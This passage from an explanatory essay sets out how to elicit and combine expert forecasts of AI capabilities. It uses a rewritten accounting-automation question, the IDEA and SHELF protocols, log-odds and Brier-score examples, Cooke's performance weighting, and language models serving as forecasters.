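Coelli and Borland suspected that the 2013 labelers had exaggerated what their technology could do. Walsh's comparison gives some evidence that the Oxford group was bolder than its peers, but none that experts in general are bolder than the public. The tournament also suggests that experts don't generally exaggerate, since AI experts gave higher probabilities to AI progress than superforecasters did and were still too low.

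The tournament's climate questions are the best evidence for Coelli and Borland's view. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. Superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the specialists by more. In both climate technology and AI, people who worked on a technology expected more of it than skilled generalists did. This made their forecasts less accurate for climate technology but more accurate for AI, so discounting specialists' forecasts in every field would have made the AI forecasts worse.

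Survey forecasts also depend on which experts respond. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, and those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates with less uncertainty. Walsh points to an older survey in which 64 percent of the delegates to a conference on general intelligence replied, about twice the overall response rate. Those delegates expected machines with general intelligence sooner than other respondents did. Readers can't tell which sort of expert labeled the occupations in Oxford.

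The 2013 labels may best fit a different bias, in which experts see the work they know best as the hardest to automate. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, the most common answers were computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by jobs in the sciences (77). The Oxford group, which Walsh says was made up of economists and machine-learning researchers, had likewise given economists a 0 (not automatable) and accountants a 1 (automatable).

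People elsewhere also seem to protect their own jobs in this way, but AI company staff no longer do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5 percent of US workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with over half of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's employees sell the technology and may be inclined to believe in it, but they also have more practice with it. Among them, 59 percent said that a task well suited to AI now takes them a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26 percent of US adults who use AI at work.

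## How should forecasts of AI capabilities be elicited from experts?

Since the 1980s, risk analysts have developed methods for getting usable probabilities from experts on subjects such as nuclear safety, volcanoes and ice sheets, a process they call *elicitation*. Their methods and the record of the exposure indices suggest nine steps.

| Step | Labeling fault it answers |
|---|---|
| 1. Write a question that a test can settle | The 2013 question had no date, cost or standard of quality |
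| 2. Ask about capability, adoption and employment separately | Readers took an estimate of capability for a forecast of job losses |
| 3. Ask for probabilities | Yes-or-no labels pushed scores toward 0 and 1 |
| 4. Include uncertain cases | The Oxford group labeled only the occupations it felt sure about |
| 5. Pair AI experts with people who do the work | The labelers called accountants automatable despite tasks such as interviewing workers |
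| 6. Record each answer before discussion | Nobody knows how many labelers there were or how far they disagreed |
| 7. Publish the spread, the cutoffs and the results under other weights | The headline numbers depended on a 0.7 cutoff and, later, on half credit for added software |
| 8. Hold back cases to test any extrapolation | A model scored 632 unlabeled occupations after tests on clear cases only |
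| 9. Repeat on a schedule | Researchers still use ratings of what a chatbot could do in early 2023 |

### Rewriting the accountant question

One of the 17 tasks that O\*NET lists for accountants is assigning entries to the proper accounts, such as deciding whether a hardware store receipt is for a repair or for new equipment. A question about that task alone can include the details missing from the original question.

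| | 2013 question | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| Work | The whole job | Assigning 2,000 entries from 20 small firms to the proper accounts |
| Tools | "State of the art" equipment, with big data available | An AI system on general sale, with the firm's receipts, list of accounts and previous year's books, and no human help |
| Quality | Tasks "sufficiently specified" | No more errors than the median of ten working bookkeepers on the same entries |
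| Cost | Not stated | At most a tenth of the bookkeepers' pay for the work |
| Date | Not stated | December 31, 2028 |
| Answer | 1 or 0 | A probability |

Without a cost limit, a developer could pass the test by running a model hundreds of times on every receipt. The firms should never have published their books, since the answers might otherwise have been in the system's training data. Comparing the system with bookkeepers avoids the need for a fixed target such as 98 percent, which might be trivial or higher than any person achieves.

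Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, recommend describing a thought experiment that someone could carry out in principle. They report that writing clear questions usually takes more time than any other part of an elicitation.

Larger questions are harder to settle, even with careful definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence for its panel as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Testing a system in every such occupation would be an enormous job, and the question depended on whether most panelists would agree that such a system exists.

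Adoption and employment need their own questions. The organizers could ask whether, by the end of 2030, at least half of small US firms will let software assign most bookkeeping entries without a person checking each one, according to a survey they name in advance. They could also ask whether the Bureau of Labor Statistics will count fewer than 1.3 million accountants and auditors in May 2030, down from 1,449,500 in 2025. An expert could give 90 percent to the capability question, 40 percent to the adoption question and 10 percent to the employment question without contradiction.

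The organizers should draw tasks at random from O\*NET's list so that they don't choose only the easy cases. Accountants on the panel would know, for example, how often someone has to phone the owner to make sense of a receipt, and AI experts would know which of these problems current systems already handle.

### Private answers, then discussion

The steps for running the panel come mostly from the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, sets out the order:

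1. The organizers recruit a diverse group.
2. Each expert studies the problem alone and gives a private first estimate.
3. The organizers show the experts how their estimates compare.
4. A facilitator leads a discussion.
5. Each expert gives a second, anonymous estimate, and the organizers combine these.

Each expert estimates the probability of an event by giving a lower bound, an upper bound and then a best estimate. Asking for the bounds first keeps the expert from anchoring on the best estimate. The discussion also reveals where experts read the question differently, which may have caused the gap between forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation".

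Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, tested the protocol in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Over four years, 150 participants answered questions about world events. Most of those who changed their estimates after discussion moved them closer to what later happened, and people who commented and shared more sources had better scores. But the study had no group that gave two estimates without a discussion in between, so thinking about the question a second time may explain some of the improvement.

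The study also found no reliable relationship between the width of a participant's bounds and the participant's accuracy. Organizers therefore shouldn't give more weight to experts who sound sure of themselves.

The Sheffield framework (SHELF) also starts with individual judgments and a discussion, but it ends with one set of probabilities for the whole group. The experts don't have to agree fully. *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan 2023) describes how they consider what a "rational impartial observer" would believe, meaning someone with no stake in the answer who has heard all their arguments. SHELF's developers, Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, wrote its documentation so that an untrained facilitator could run a competent session.

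SHELF's single agreed distribution is useful to someone who has to make one decision, such as how large a clinical trial should be. IDEA is the better choice for forecasts of AI because it keeps the experts' disagreement on record. Hanea and colleagues also warn that groups seeking consensus can become overconfident, and that other researchers can't easily reproduce the result. SHELF does record the experts' private first estimates, so organizers could publish those next to the agreed distribution.

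### Combining five probabilities

Suppose five experts give their second estimates for the accounting question. Experts A, B and C build AI systems, and D and E are accountants. Their probabilities (all invented) are 0.99, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30.

The simplest combination is the mean, which is $3.19/5 = 0.638$. The median is 0.60. A third rule averages the log-odds, which are

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

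The five log-odds are 4.60, 1.39, 0.41, 0 and −0.85. Their average is 1.11, which converts back to a probability of 0.75.

The log-odds average is higher because it treats 0.99 as a much stronger forecast than 0.80. If expert A had said 0.999 instead, the mean would have stayed at 0.64, but the log-odds average would have risen to 0.83. An answer of exactly 1 would have pulled it to 1, whatever the other experts answered. Log-odds averaging suits experts who choose extreme probabilities with care, but it is risky with people who write "99 percent" to mean "almost certainly".

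With Frey and Osborne's cutoff of 0.7, the task would count as high risk under the log-odds average but not under the mean or the median. Giving the two accountants half the total weight would lower the mean to 0.60. Publishing only one of these numbers would also hide that the AI builders averaged 0.80 and the accountants 0.40.

Once the organizers have run the test, they can score every forecast. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability $p$ and the outcome $x$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

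$$B = (p - x)^2.$$

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. (Some researchers add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score.) The score rewards honesty because an expert who believes the probability is $q$ but reports $p$ expects a score of $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is lowest when $p = q$.

| Forecast | Probability | Score if no system passes | Score if a system passes |
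|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.000 |
| Expert B | 0.80 | 0.640 | 0.040 |
| Expert C | 0.60 | 0.360 | 0.160 |
| Expert D | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Expert E | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| Mean | 0.638 | 0.407 | 0.131 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.360 | 0.160 |
| Log-odds average | 0.752 | 0.565 | 0.062 |

If no system passes, expert E has the best score, and the median is the best of the three combinations. If a system passes, expert A and the log-odds average score best instead. A single outcome is very weak evidence of who forecasts well, so the organizers need scores from many questions.

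The mean's Brier score, however, is guaranteed to be no worse than the average of the experts' own scores. Here that average is 0.464 if no system passes and 0.188 if one does. The mean's score is better by 0.057 in both cases, which is the variance of the five probabilities.

### Does performance weighting beat simple averaging?

Organizers could give more weight to experts who have done well before. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Experts answer the questions of interest and also calibration questions, which come from their own field and have answers that the organizers know or will soon learn.

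For each quantity, an expert names a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four ranges, and for a well-calibrated expert the true answers should fall into them 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. If $\pi_i$ is the expected share for range $i$, and $s_i$ is the actual share among $n$ calibration questions, the calibration score is

$$C = 1 - F_3\!\left(2n\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{\pi_i}\right),$$

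where $F_3$ is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. It is a p-value, roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would look this bad through luck. Take an expert who answers ten calibration questions, with the misses and the hits each spread about evenly on both sides of the medians. If one true answer falls outside the expert's 90 percent interval, as expected, $C$ is about 0.68. With four outside it is 0.10, and with six it is 0.002.

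Experts could easily get a good calibration score by giving very wide intervals, so the model also measures how informative (narrow) the intervals are. Each expert's weight is based on the product of the two scores, and badly calibrated experts can get no weight.

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies that had used the model, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three quarters of the experts were so badly calibrated that a standard statistical test would reject their probabilities. The researchers calculated weights from 80 percent of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Most of their advantage came from narrower intervals, and their calibration was slightly worse.

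The gain in the accuracy of single best guesses is smaller than the paper reports. It says that, compared with averaging the experts' medians, performance weighting reduced prediction error by 65 percent and equal weighting of their full distributions reduced it by 46 percent. But those figures come from error ratios: averaging the medians produced errors 1.65 and 1.46 times as large as the other two methods, so the actual reductions were 39 and 32 percent. Errors under equal weights were therefore only about 13 percent larger than under performance weights. The comparison also seems to have used the same questions to set the weights and to score them, which would make performance weighting look more accurate than it is.

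Most of the improvement therefore came from combining experts' whole distributions instead of their best guesses. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. A few very high guesses pulled the average of their medians up to 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200.

Averaging the ends of the experts' intervals is also a mistake. If one expert's 90 percent interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts think very unlikely.

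The evidence for performance weights is weaker for yes-or-no events like the accounting test. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, point out that this evidence comes from studies of measurable quantities, and that scoring probabilities reliably takes many more calibration questions. In the intelligence tournament, performance weights gave a slight improvement that could have been due to chance. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, more than an expert panel has time for.

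One strong new AI model can raise the scores on ten benchmarks at once, so an expert who underestimated all ten may have made only one mistake. But the formula for $C$ treats the ten as independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

When combining experts' probabilities for AI events, equal weights are the sensible default until the panel has a long track record. The organizers could also change the accounting question to ask how many of the 2,000 entries the best system will misplace. Each expert's percentiles would then give a probability for any threshold, so nobody would have to defend a single cutoff. Earlier runs of the same test could serve as calibration questions, provided the experts haven't seen the results.

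### Extending the answers and asking again

Experts can't judge all of O\*NET's roughly 19,000 tasks, so a model will probably have to predict most of the judgments. If the panel judges 200 randomly chosen tasks, the organizers could fit the model to 150 and check its predictions for the other 50. The 50 should include tasks the panel disagreed on, which the Oxford test left out.

That check shows only whether the model can imitate the panel. To find out whether the panel is right, the organizers would have to run real tests on some of the tasks once the date arrives. Nobody has done even 20 such tests for the 2013 labels.

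Asking the same people the same questions again shows who changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with a ten-level scale of technological importance, on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. It compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. The experts' average forecast for AI's level in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. No test can settle what AI's level is, but a change in who answered can't explain the rise.

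Surveying experts on a fixed schedule may be too slow. While the spring 2026 survey was open, the length of software task that AI could usually complete doubled from 1.5 to 3 hours, almost reaching the panel's forecast for the end of the year. Organizers could repeat a question every six months, and also whenever a result falls outside most panelists' forecast intervals.

### What a test can miss

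A system could pass the accounting test and still miss a fraudulent invoice. Questions that a test can settle favor work with clear right answers, which AI also tends to master first. A panel that used only such questions could be well calibrated and still give a misleading picture of AI's ability to do accounting.

Practitioners can reduce this problem by listing what the test leaves out. Organizers can then add questions that accountants settle by judging work without knowing whether a person or a machine did it. Evaluators in the Remote Labor Index nearly always agreed with one another, so judgments of loosely defined work don't have to be arbitrary.

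Distant forecasts are harder to improve. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their views about long-run risks such as human extinction. Accurate forecasts of AI performance on accounting tests in 2028 would therefore be a weak reason to trust the same person's forecast for 2060.

Benchmarks can also overstate performance on real work, as Epoch AI found when it gave leading models its own staff's tasks. The accounting test uses real records, but it gives the system a tidy folder for each firm. A better version would have the system keep a few firms' books for a month and deal with missing receipts. Tests like this would cost more, so the organizers might run them for only a few tasks and use the results to correct the forecasts for the other tasks.

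Few people know both accounting and AI well. Discussion can partly make up for that, but a small panel with interviews takes time and skilled staff. Cooke and colleagues think finding qualified analysts is the harder problem. They advise against mailing a questionnaire to many experts and hoping that enough reply. The large surveys of AI researchers work in roughly this way, though they are still useful for tracking opinion in the field. For a forecast that a test will settle, ten people who have read the same description of the task are probably more useful than a thousand who haven't.

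### Language models as panelists

AI systems could answer thousands of questions at little cost, and they now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts in the comparison dated from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is fair, and the institute had listed the same caveat.

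*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a newer comparison with live competitors, reports that ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The result is in the same direction as the institute's, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

Forecasts of AI progress are an exception to this good record. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, not long before OpenAI announced a solution. Adding AI forecasters to the panel would have made that forecast more precise but no more accurate, because they made the same mistake as the human forecasters.

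Choosing among models does help with errors that they don't share. In the Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question, a far worse result than the ten best bots had. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a group of language models. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but fragile when some were unreliable, whereas Cooke's method could identify the unreliable ones from their answers to test questions. Language models can answer hundreds of these questions without getting tired, so performance weights are more practical for them than for people.

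The organizers should still publish the models' forecasts in a separate column instead of averaging them with the experts'. Once the accounting test has a result, they can score the people and the models separately and see whether both were wrong in the same direction.
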